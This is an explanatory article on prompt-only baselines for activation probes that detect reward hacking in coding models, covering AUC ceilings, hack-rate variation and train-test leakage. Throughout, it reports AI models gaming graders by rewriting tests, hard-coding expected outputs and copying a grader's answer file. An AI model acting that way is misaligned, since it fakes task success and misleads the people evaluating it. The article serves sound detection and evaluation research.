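# Prompt-only probes: checking whether a behavioural label can be predicted from the task statement alone

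## What a prompt-only probe is and what it checks

A prompt-only probe is a classifier that uses only the task statement to predict what a language model did in its response. Researchers use it to check activation probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect behaviour, such as cheating on a programming test, from the numbers a model computes internally. If a prompt-only probe does nearly as well as an activation probe, the activation probe may have learned to identify the task but little about how the model carried it out.

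Suppose a coding model answers a few hundred programming problems, many times each. A research team labels every answer as hacked (it games the tests) or honest, trains a probe on the model's activations, and reports that the probe separates the two kinds with an AUC of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe may be detecting hacking, or it may be recognising the problems on which this model tends to hack. Some problems have weak tests, and others are so hard that the model almost never solves them honestly. If most of the hacked answers come from such problems, a probe that recognises those problems will score well even if it doesn't detect hacking. An AUC this high is realistic. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports 0.9467 for a linear probe on the recorded attempts of agents, although that probe uses embeddings from a small separate encoder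 rather than the agent's own activations.

### Activations, linear probes and AUC

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the incoming vector. The running sum for each token is called the residual stream, and the vectors in it are the model's activations, or hidden states. Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model that is the main subject of Kazei (2026), *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, has 28 layers, and each vector holds 2,048 numbers.

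A linear probe takes one such vector h and turns it into a probability that the response carries the label of interest:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, the average over examples of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a hacked response and 0 for an honest one.

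A response may run to hundreds of tokens, but the formula takes a single vector, so the probe needs a way to combine tokens. One probe variant on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog averages the activations over all tokens in the sequence. A version in *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each generated token separately and averages the eight highest scores. Even if the average excludes the prompt's tokens, the probe can still pick up information about the task, because the model computes each response token's activations using everything before it, including the prompt.

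*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that probing became popular in the second half of the 2010s, when researchers used it to test whether a layer's activations contain syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it, or whether it came from the prompt or from something the model did. A prompt-only probe gives evidence about where the information came from.

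AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers abbreviate as AUROC. It measures how well the scores rank hacked responses above honest ones. It equals the fraction of all pairs of one hacked and one honest response in which the hacked one has the higher score, with each tie counted as ½.

We can use this definition to calculate the AUC in the opening example. Suppose the model hacks 95% of the time on half of the problems and 5% of the time on the other half, and a classifier's only input is which half a problem belongs to, not the answer itself. A random hacked answer comes from the first half with probability 0.95, and a random honest answer comes from the second half with probability 0.95. The classifier therefore ranks a pair correctly with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. It ties with probability 0.095, when both answers come from the same half.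 Its AUC is 0.9025 + 0.095/2 = 0.95.

That figure is a pooled AUC, which compares answers across problems as well as within them. A within-problem AUC compares only answers to the same problem, then averages over problems. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a study of probes that predict whether a model's reasoning will succeed, Bulut (2026) points out that any score computed from the problem alone is the same for all answers to that problem, so every within-problem pair is a tie and the within-problem AUC is exactly 0.5. Many studies collect only one answer per problem and so have no such pairs to compare. For these studies, only an explicit question-only baseline can separate the effect of the attempt from the effect of the problem.

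### Reward hacking and its labels

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the intended task. In programming, the grader is usually a set of tests. A model can rewrite the tests' assertions, hard-code the expected outputs, or write code that handles only the inputs it can see. A behavioural label records whether the model did something like this in a given response.

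Such labels rest on evidence that the probe does not receive. Jiang and colleagues, whose agent Qwen3-8B writes code over several turns, gave a judge model (GPT-5.4) the problem, the original and final tests, the final files and the outcomes of running them. They also kept a hidden suite of 12 test cases per problem to establish whether the code worked. They used two separate labels. One marks any attempt at a shortcut, and the other marks only shortcuts that succeed, meaning that the answer passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. An agent that deletes one failing test but then fails another visible test gets the attempt label but not the success label. A prompt-only score therefore applies to one definition of the label, and researchers who change the definition have to recompute it.

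One sampled response, or one whole attempt by an agent, is a rollout, and the share of rollouts on a problem that carry the hack label is that problem's hack rate. Prompt leakage, in the sense that matters here, is information in the prompt that predicts the label. (In security the phrase has another meaning, a model revealing its system prompt, and this is the subject of Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *I’ve Decided to Leak*.)

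### The forms a prompt-only probe takes

The simplest prompt-only probe uses word counts. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) represents a task statement by how often each word occurs in it, scaled down for words that occur in most statements. A logistic regression then gives each word a weight, and a person can inspect the weights to see which words predict the label. Hand-made features can replace or supplement the word counts. Bulut's question-only baseline for mathematics problems uses the human difficulty rating, the topic, five surface statistics such as character count and the number of numerals, and the identity of the model. Kazei fits four text baselines, from plain TF-IDF to one that includes the annotator's expected difficulty of the question, and compares every activation probe with the strongest of the four.

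Two problems may require the same algorithm but be worded differently, and a linear model on word counts cannot capture that similarity. An embedding model turns each text into one vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Running the logistic regression on that vector instead of the word counts partly fixes the problem.

A still stronger form uses the activations of a different language model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compare several of these forms for predicting whether a given model will answer a question correctly. They passed the question to that model, to two other models of similar size and to an embedding model, took the hidden state at the final token of the question, and trained a logistic regression on each. Probes on the other models have no access to the first model's internals, but they can still do well because models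 tend to fail on the same questions. In this study, any two of the language models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, find something similar without a probe. Among models that take images as well as text, the average accuracy of the other models identified which of two kinds of visual task was harder for a given model in 94% of comparisons.

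The last form uses the studied model's own activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model produces any output. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, choose among the last few positions of the chat template, the fixed formatting that follows the user's text and opens the model's turn. Language models of this kind have causal attention, so the computation at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. The vector at the last prompt token therefore depends only on the prompt and the model's weights. If the model answers the same prompt a hundred times with random sampling and hacks in forty of them, all hundred rollouts share this vector, and no probe on it can tell which rollouts contain hacks.

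A probe on the model's hidden state at the last prompt token therefore meets the definition of a prompt-only probe. It differs in kind from the other forms because the same weights produce both the hidden state and the response. By the last prompt token, the model may already have computed something that makes it more likely to hack, refuse or answer wrongly, and this may not be detectable by anyone else reading the text. Ashuach and colleagues write the hidden state as a combination of a public part, which covers features of the question that any model could extract, and a private part, such as whether this model managed to retrieve the relevant fact. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between question-side information, such as the subject or whether the question is multiple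 choice, and model-side information.

A gap between word counts and the model's own activations does not by itself show that the activations contain information private to that model. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted the success of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems with an AUC of 0.84 from its activations before generation, against 0.64 from TF-IDF. The activations may contain information about the model's own chance of success, or they may only summarise the problem's difficulty much better than word counts do. Another model's activations help separate these explanations, because they summarise the problem about equally well but contain none of the first model's private state. Ashuach and colleagues made this comparison on questions where the two models' results differed, and found a modest private signal for factual questions and none for mathematics.

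A high score means different things for different forms of the probe. If TF-IDF predicts the hack label, the dataset has a problem that anyone can find by counting words in the prompts. If only the model's own last-prompt-token activations predict it, they may reflect a subtle feature of the task, or they may be a real advance sign of what the model is about to do, which could give developers an early warning. In both cases, the probe's input does not include the behaviour itself.

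### The score to beat

To detect behaviour, an activation probe must use information that is not in the task statement, which was fixed before the behaviour took place. A high score alone does not show that it does, because the activations also contain information about the task. The prompt-only score estimates how much of the performance the task could account for, so it is the baseline that the activation probe has to beat. If the prompt-only probe scores 0.55 and the activation probe scores 0.95, something other than the prompt must explain most of the result. If the prompt-only probe scores 0.93 instead, the same 0.95 is very weak evidence that the activation probe detects behaviour.

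For the comparison to be fair, both classifiers need the same labels and the same training and test split, preferably with no problem appearing in both sets. The prompt-only baseline should also be the strongest that the researchers can find, as in Kazei's procedure, because a weak baseline makes the probe look better than it is. On Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei's probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the strongest text baseline at distinguishing upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers. For plain correctness the margin was 2.4 points, which is within the variation between folds of the data. Kazei cautions that small margins can be misleading because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four, so the probe would come out slightly ahead even if the activations held no extra information.

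Two classifiers can have similar scores but use different information. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683, and a baseline of question features and token log-probabilities reached 0.681. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its score by about 0.05, so they contained some information that the baseline lacked. Training a combined classifier and measuring the gain is therefore more informative than comparing separate scores, and it takes little extra work once both sets of features exist.

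The highest score a prompt-only probe can reach depends on how much hack rates vary between problems. If the model hacks every problem equally often, the score should be near 0.5 whatever classifier is used. But a score near 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that hack rates are equal, because the classifier may be too simple to detect how the prompt determines the label.

### Hypothesis-only baselines and control tasks

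Withholding part of the input to see whether a classifier needs it is a practice that comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. A system should need both sentences to do this. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone in ten datasets. In six of them, it significantly beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. On SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, its accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for the baseline.

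Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67.0% on SNLI with a hypothesis-only classifier that just counts words and word pairs. They found that the crowd workers, who had to write one hypothesis for each label, tended to use "nobody" or "never" for contradictions and generic words like "animal" for hypotheses that followed from the premise. The group then retested three leading systems on only the examples that the classifier got wrong, and the best of the three dropped from 86.5% to 72.7%. Both groups urged others to take the problem into account when evaluating new systems, and the hypothesis-only baseline is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds it with a pretrained transformer instead of word counts. A prompt-only probe applies the same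 design to behaviour by withholding the response from the classifier.

Control tasks test for a different problem, which is that the probe itself may have done the learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The extra layer added almost no accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity,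 which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects that the random task is nothing like natural language, because the best possible model for it just memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for any word not in its training data.

Work on behaviour more often uses a simpler related check, the shuffled-label control. The researcher randomly shuffles the labels across the training examples, retrains the same probe and scores it on held-out data. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) applied this control to a probe for malicious instructions hidden in what a computer-using agent sees. The probe had 107,520 inputs and fitted the shuffled training labels perfectly (AUC 1.000), but scored only 0.492 on the real test labels. This shows that the probe can memorise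 noise, and that doing so does not help it predict the test labels. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small experiment on a planted grading bug, the same kind of control gave 0.54.

A shuffled-label control cannot detect prompt leakage, because shuffling breaks every link between the label and the input, including the link between the label and the problem. If hacks occur mainly on problems with weak tests, the real probe can use that pattern and the shuffled one cannot, so the wide gap between them looks like a good result even if it comes from leakage. Hypothesis-only baselines and prompt-only probes test the dataset by keeping the labels and removing the part of the input that ought to matter. Random labels are the right way to check whether a large probe has memorised its training examples, which these baselines do not test.

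Shuffling labels can test how much a probe relies on the prompt if the labels are shuffled within groups in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar confound, in which a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning predicts the label. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by working out the position. A stricter control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes the link between labels and individual states. The real probes beat this stricter control at all 50 of the main settings, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. A similar control for reward hacking would shuffle hacked and honest labels among the rollouts of each problem, preserving each problem's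 hack rate but removing the link between labels and individual responses. The score of a probe retrained on these labels, measured on held-out problems, would estimate how well a probe can predict the label by recognising the problem alone.

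## How the task statement comes to predict a hacking label

A classifier that sees only the task statement can predict hacking only to the extent that hack rates differ between problems. Let p_i be the hack rate of problem i, meaning the probability that one sampled response to it is a hack. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a coding model in a similar way. It simulates reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For each prompt, the simulator stores the probabilities that a response is correct, a hack, or something else. In the paper's main setting, the starting probabilities come from 1,024 sampled responses to each of 992 LeetCode programming exercises. The paper also sorts the prompts by hack rate to see how their order affects training. No prompt-only classifier for that model could do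 better than this sorted list.

### The best possible prompt-only score

A prompt-only classifier gives every response to problem i the same score. Let p_i be the fraction of those responses that are hacks, and suppose every problem has the same number of responses. If we draw two problems i and j independently at random, and then one random response to each, the response to i is a hack and the response to j is honest with probability p_i(1 − p_j). The reverse has probability p_j(1 − p_i). Averaged over i and j, each probability is p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the mean hack rate, so the chance of drawing one hack and one honest response is 2p̄(1 − p̄). The AUC is the share of these mixed pairs in which the hack has the higher score, with ties counted as half.

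If every problem has the same hack rate, then when one of two problems is hacked and the other is not, each is equally likely to be the hacked one. A classifier that sees only the prompt therefore ranks the pair correctly half of the time, and its AUC is 0.5 apart from sampling noise. This holds for any function of the prompt, from a word count to a large neural network.

If p_i is larger than p_j, the classifier does better to score i higher, because p_i(1 − p_j) − p_j(1 − p_i) = p_i − p_j. Ranking the problems by hack rate makes the better choice for every pair at once, so no other function of the prompt can beat it. In each pair it succeeds with the larger of the two probabilities, which equals

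½ [p_i(1 − p_j) + p_j(1 − p_i) + |p_i − p_j|]

Averaging this over i and j gives p̄(1 − p̄) + ½E|p_i − p_j|, where E denotes the average. Dividing by 2p̄(1 − p̄), the chance of a mixed pair, gives the highest AUC that a prompt-only probe can reach:

AUC = 1/2 + E|p_i − p_j| / (4p̄(1 − p̄))

Statisticians call E|p_i − p_j| Gini's mean difference, and the Gini coefficient of income inequality is derived from it. The result is standard. In *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008) prove that the best way to rank items with yes-or-no labels is by each item's probability of a yes, and their expressions for the smallest ranking error and for AUC combine into the formula above. The formula still holds if some problems have more responses than others, as long as i and j are drawn in proportion to each problem's number of responses.

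Suppose a model hacks 80% of the time on half the problems and 20% of the time on the other half. The mean p̄ is 0.5, so the denominator is 1. Two random problems come from different halves half the time, and their hack rates then differ by 0.6, so E|p_i − p_j| is 0.3. The ceiling is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.80. A classifier that can identify which half a problem belongs to can reach this score without using the responses.

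The same classifier has a within-problem AUC of 0.5. If a problem has eight hacks and two honest responses, all 16 pairs of a hack and an honest response are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 8/16.

Mixed pairs of responses to the same problem have almost no weight in the pooled AUC. With 200 problems and the 80/20 rates, they make up only about 0.3% of all mixed pairs, so a probe could get every one of them wrong and its pooled AUC would fall by less than half a percentage point.

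Hack rates in practice can be much more uneven than 80/20. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how recent models raised their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, among other exploits. METR, which evaluates what AI models can do on their own, counted the hacks of OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The model hacked in 6 of 24 runs of a task about speeding up a low-level GPU program, in 12 of 28 runs of a task about solving contest problems in the language Rust, and in all 21 runs of a task called Optimize LLM Foundry. METR lists no hacks in the other 55 runs. A classifier that received only the name of the task, and ranked tasks by these rates, would have an AUC of 0.93. The true figure may be a little lower, because METR read every run only on the three tasks where it had already found hacks among the high scorers, and it could have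 missed some on other tasks.

The formula describes a classifier that knows every problem's hack rate, but a real classifier has to learn these rates. If a problem appears in both the training and the test data, the classifier can memorize how often the model hacked it. For a new problem, the classifier needs a feature of the prompt that correlates with the hack rate, and coding data contain many such features.

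### Why hack rates differ between problems

Hard problems often lead to shortcuts because writing a correct algorithm takes more work as a problem gets harder, while returning stored answers for the visible examples takes the same few lines of code. One hack in Deng and colleagues' data, for a grid-colouring problem, returns 580986 for a 5×5 grid, stored values for two other sizes, and 0 for everything else. Deng and colleagues suggest that hacking spreads more easily on difficult prompts because it has little competition from correct responses, which are rare there.

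Evaluations of agents mostly find more hacking on harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step data and programming tasks that offered shortcuts. Models that almost never took a shortcut on the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had five models play three puzzle games at five difficulty levels each, with a hidden solution file and a bug in the game's source code available as hacks. Tower of Hanoi was made harder by adding disks and Wordle by allowing fewer guesses, and for most models and games the hack rate rose with each level. A prompt-only probe can use this pattern from the number of disks alone. In *SpecBench* (2026), which gives coding agents long programming projects, project size similarly predicts hacking. The benchmark measures hacking as a gap in percentage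 points, and the worst gap was 21 points on projects with under 10,000 lines of code in the reference solution and 100 points on projects with over 25,000.

Harder problems can also be hacked less often. The models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) hacked less often on LeetCode problems than on HumanEval, an easier set of short Python exercises. The paper's explanation is that harder problems are also harder to hack successfully. The direction makes no difference to a prompt-only probe, because the formula contains only the absolute gap between hack rates, and a classifier can learn to give easy problems the higher score.

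A loophole that exists in only some of the prompts has a more direct effect. In one of Deng and colleagues' two settings, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but does not show the function. The model can then write its own run_tests() that passes any solution. Every prompt in that setting mentions the function. If a research team instead mentioned it in only half of its prompts, and the model never hacked without the mention, the function's name would predict the label with an AUC of at least 0.75, however rarely the model used the loophole. The AUC would be 0.83 if the model used the loophole on half of the prompts that mentioned the function.

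The model o3 hacked in 30.4% of runs on METR's RE-Bench suite and in 0.7% of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader suite. METR first suggests that RE-Bench tasks let the model see the entire scoring function, which makes it easier to bypass and may give the model the idea of doing so. METR also mentions that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the software around the model was different, so the cause is unsettled. Whichever explanation is right, a prompt-only probe would predict hacking better if it could tell the two suites apart from their task statements.

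Some task statements do not mention the loophole that an agent exploits. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent has to filter a 50-megabyte log and write out the matching identifiers. In one run, o3 listed the directory, found a file meant for the grader that already contained the identifiers, and copied them. The task statement does not mention this file. When Thaman removed the agent's access to it, the same agent solved the task honestly. If a dataset contained both versions under the same task statement, a prompt-only probe could not tell them apart, and the prompt's hack rate would be an average over the two. An activation probe could, because the directory listing appears in the agent's context during the run. So even if a prompt-only probe scores at chance, an activation probe may still be detecting the file and ignoring what the agent does with it.

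Tests that no honest solution can pass raise hack rates further. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created such tests for *ImpossibleBench* by changing existing benchmarks. One task asks for a function that counts certain integers in a range. The correct result for the inputs 10, 20 and 3 is 2, but they changed the test to expect 3, which they call a one-off change. Their conflicting variants keep the original test and add a copy with a different expected value, so one function would have to return two results for the same input. Any submission that passes has violated the specification. GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting tasks built from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs.

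Ordinary benchmarks contain faulty tests too. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and found nine that were ambiguous, either because the grader accepts only one of several valid outputs or because a test case breaks the problem's rules. OpenAI's coding agent Codex hard-coded test cases on four of these nine problems and on one of the other 145. Knowing only which problems were ambiguous, one could predict the hard-coding with an AUC of 0.88. It is less clear whether a given prompt-only probe could do the same. In a one-off test, the only clue is a single wrong number, which a probe based on word counts will almost certainly miss. A language model that has partly worked out the answer by the end of the prompt might register that the number conflicts with it.

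The wording of the instructions can matter more than the problem. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest asks the model to follow the specification and pass all tests, while the strictest tells it to stop and explain if a test contradicts the specification. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with looser wording to 1% with stricter wording. In a dataset split evenly between the two wordings, the ceiling would be 0.96, and a probe could reach it by detecting the word "STOP".

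Other models and tasks respond much less. With the strictest prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. METR tested four additions to the Optimize LLM Foundry prompt, with 20 runs each. Without any addition, o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs. The rate was also 80% with "Please do not cheat" and 95% with a request to use only the methods that the designer intended. Roth and colleagues found that forbidding hacks lowered the rate in all five models, although not to zero, while threatening the model with replacement had little effect. The result can also depend on which files an agent may change. When Jiang and colleagues removed the sentences that permitted shortcuts, the share of attempts with a shortcut fell from 22% to 0.9% if the test file was read-only, but it did not fall if the agent could edit the tests. So in a dataset with several prompt templates, the template may predict the hacking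 label well or hardly at all, and the only way to find out is to compute the hack rate for each template.

Finally, a team may merge data from sources with different rates. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. An equal mixture would have a ceiling of at least 0.88, the score of a classifier given only the source. The sources are easy to tell apart, because SWE-bench prompts describe faults in existing software and LiveCodeBench prompts are self-contained puzzles. A probe trained on the mixture could therefore score well by detecting bug reports.

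When a dataset merges responses from several models, the hacking label can be confounded with which model wrote the response. A prompt-only probe cannot detect this confound if every model answers the same problems, because the prompt then contains no clue to which model responded. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) built its probe's coding data from a base model and three further versions that had learned to hack in training. It used only medium and hard problems that the base model did not already solve reliably, which should bring the hack rates of the remaining problems closer together.

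### Single responses and scarce hacks

Many studies collect one response per prompt and use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. The prompt and the model's weights then determine the response and its label, as long as any tools or test programs are also deterministic. Each problem's hack rate is therefore either 0 or 1. Two randomly chosen problems have different hack rates with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the mean hack rate, so the formula gives a ceiling of 1 whatever the value of p̄.

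When the model's output is deterministic, the prompt determines the label, so running the model again on the same prompt would predict it perfectly. A score of 0.52 from a prompt-only probe therefore applies only to that probe, with its features and amount of training data, and a stronger one might do better. A careful paper would report that TF-IDF with logistic regression could not predict the label, and would name the other classifiers tried. With random sampling and many responses per prompt, the same prompt can lead to both outcomes, which can keep even the best possible probe from scoring 1.

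Estimating that limit accurately takes many responses per problem. Suppose the true hack rate is 50% on every problem, so the correct ceiling is 0.5, and a team samples five responses to each. By chance, some problems will show four or five hacks and others one or none. Putting these observed rates into the formula gives about 0.75. With a single response per problem it gives 1, as in the greedy case, even though the prompts contain no information about hacking. With 1,024 responses, the number Deng and colleagues used, the error shrinks to about 0.02. A team with fewer responses can estimate the hack rates from half of them and compute the AUC on the other half. This removes the upward bias, but the result may fall below the ceiling because noisy estimates rank some problems in the wrong order.

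Very low and very high hack rates also make a probe's score unstable, because one class has few examples. Rare hacks can still be predictable. If a model hacks half of the time on one problem in a hundred and never on the rest, the AUC ceiling is above 0.99, but a study of that model will have few hacks to score. Gabor and colleagues recorded five hard-coded solutions from Codex, four of them on ambiguous problems, which gave the AUC of 0.88 above. If only three had been on ambiguous problems, the AUC would have been 0.78. For a classifier with no information, scored on 5 hacks and 149 honest responses, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.13, so luck can easily produce 0.35 or 0.65. More honest responses would hardly help, since the error depends mainly on the size of the smaller class. Gabor and colleagues had the same problem when they compared language models as judges of hacking.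 The judges had 12 examples to find, too few to separate the best judges with confidence.

Responses to the same problem tend to be similar, so the number of separate problems with hacks is often a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of hacks. For example, the eight hacks that METR found on HCAST came from only two task families.

The same arithmetic applies when nearly every response is a hack, because honest responses are then the scarce class. All 21 runs on Optimize LLM Foundry were hacks, so the within-problem AUC is undefined, with no honest run to compare against. One model can pass through both extremes on the same problems. In the training runs of Deng and colleagues, hacking could start out rare and come to dominate, and they define its onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. A checkpoint from around that step has plenty of both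 classes, but one from the beginning or end of such a run may have too few examples of one class to score any probe reliably, whether or not it is prompt-only.

### How an activation probe inherits the prompt's score

Activations at later tokens still contain information about the prompt, since the model computes them from everything before them. The response also repeats parts of the task. The LeetCode prompts of Deng and colleagues require a method with a particular name, such as findNthDigit, which both honest and dishonest responses have to use. Even a classifier given only the finished code could usually identify the problem.

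Training gives the probe a reason to use this information. For a response to problem i, Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of a hack into two terms:

log [p_i / (1 − p_i)] + log [P(response | hack, i) / P(response | honest, i)]

The left-hand term depends only on the problem, and the right-hand term measures what the response adds. The best possible probe uses both. In the 80/20 example, knowing which half a problem belongs to lowers the average cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.50 without any information about behaviour. A linear probe that can recover the hack rate from the activations will put weight on it, and its pooled AUC will be about 0.80 even if the right-hand term contributes nothing.

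More often, the probe will detect some behaviour, and leakage will make it look better at this than it is. Suppose the evidence from the response is weak and separates hacks from honest responses to the same problem with an AUC of only 0.70. Assume also that this evidence is normally distributed with equal spread in each class. A probe that optimally combines it with the 80/20 hack rates reaches a pooled AUC of 0.86. A reader who saw only that figure would think the probe was fairly good at detecting hacking. On new problems with equal hack rates, it could do no better than 0.70, and it might do worse because the weights it learned for telling problems apart would now add noise.

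Splitting the data by problem does not prevent this, because a probe that has learned that long, difficult contest problems tend to be hacked can apply that to problems it has never seen. By the formula, keeping equal numbers of hacked and honest responses for each problem lowers the prompt-only ceiling to 0.5, since every problem then has a hack rate of 50%. This balancing also removes every problem on which the model always or never hacks. On a suite like RE-Bench, that would leave two of the tasks for which METR reported counts.

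## Probes tested on problems they were trained on

A probe can use the prompt to score higher, either by memorising how often the model hacks each problem or by relying on features such as length and difficulty that carry over to new problems. A pooled AUC does not distinguish between the two, and splitting the data by problem prevents only the memorisation.

Suppose a team collects ten rollouts on each of 200 problems and puts a random 20% of the rollouts in the test set. For any test rollout, the chance that the other nine rollouts of the same problem are all in the test set too is about one in two million, so the probe has almost certainly trained on at least one of them. If each activation vector has 2,048 numbers, a linear probe has more than enough weights to give each of the 200 problems its own score.

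Suppose the hack rates are again 80% on half the problems and 20% on the rest, so a prompt-only probe can score at most 0.80. If nothing in the text indicates which half a problem belongs to, the probe can still score close to 0.80 under the random split by memorising the problems, but it will score about 0.5 on new ones. If the often-hacked problems all mention a grid and the others never do, it will score about 0.80 under either split.

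Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. One of their eight types, also known as group leakage, is dependence between training and test samples, as when a study uses tissue images from the same patient in both sets. They make an exception for claims about data with the same dependence. A team that will only monitor a model on the same 200 problems may therefore fairly test its probe on them, although the score still won't show whether the probe detects hacking or has memorised each problem's hack rate.

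### Pairs that cross the split

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two scores from an earlier version of the paper. It studies Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that runs the same layers four times for every token, using pairs of replies to the same request, one of which a person preferred. A linear probe took as input the difference Δ between the hidden states of the two replies. Each pair supplied two rows, Δ with one label and −Δ with the other, and the earlier version assigned rows to training and test sets at random. The probe had no constant term, so its score for −Δ was exactly the negative of its score for Δ. When a pair was split between the two sets and the probe classified the training row correctly, it also classified the test row correctly.

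That probe's reported accuracy was 84.5%. After Kirin split the data by pair, accuracy fell to 61.5% when the probe read the last loop and 60.6% when it read all four. The new test also used 40,000 pairs instead of 1,000 examples, so the split may not explain the whole drop.

Another probe in the earlier version read one reply at a time and labelled it preferred or rejected. Its accuracy was 21.75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The earlier version presented the wide gap between the probes as evidence that the model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. With the data split by pair, the single-reply probe labels 54.9% of replies correctly. When Kirin used it to rank the two replies in a pair, it was right 60.8% of the time, which is within sampling error of the other probe's 61.5%.

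### How memorising leads to scores below chance

The replies in a pair follow the same conversation, so their activations are nearly the same. We can write the activations as c + d for the preferred reply and c − d for the rejected one, where c is the large part they share and d is half the small difference between them. Suppose the preferred reply is in the training set and the rejected one is in the test set.

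Training raises the probe's score for c + d, because that row has the positive label. The shared part c is large and specific to this pair, so an easy way to raise the score is to choose weights w that make w · c positive. The test row then scores w · c − w · d. This score should be negative, but it will be only if w · d, the evidence about preference, is larger than w · c, what the probe memorised about the pair. If w · d is smaller, the test row gets its partner's label, which is always wrong. The same happens with the signs reversed if the rejected reply is the one in training.

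A probe that memorised its training data perfectly and had no real evidence to use would get every test row wrong if that row's partner was in training. With 80% of rows in training, about 80% of test rows have their partner there. The probe can only guess on the rest, so its accuracy would be about 10%. In Kirin's data, 74% of test replies had their partner in training. If the probe was right on about 55% of the others, as under the corrected split, its overall accuracy of 21.75% implies that it was right on only about one in ten of the replies with a partner in training.

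The same pattern appears in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026), which studies what happens when a text contradicts what a model has memorised. The probe was trained on NQ-Swap, which stores each question twice, once with a passage that supports the known answer and once with a passage in which another name or date replaces it. The probe used the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last prompt token to tell the two versions apart. At layer 8, held-out accuracy was 0.244 when rows were split at random and 0.56 when both versions of each example were kept on the same side of the split. Other layers did much better, with the best reaching about 0.88 under the corrected split.

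Yen concludes that held-out accuracy under a leaky split can't be used to choose a layer. Reversing the predictions of a probe that scores 0.244 would not fix the problem either, because the reversed probe would score 0.756 on near-copies of its training data but do slightly worse than guessing on new examples.

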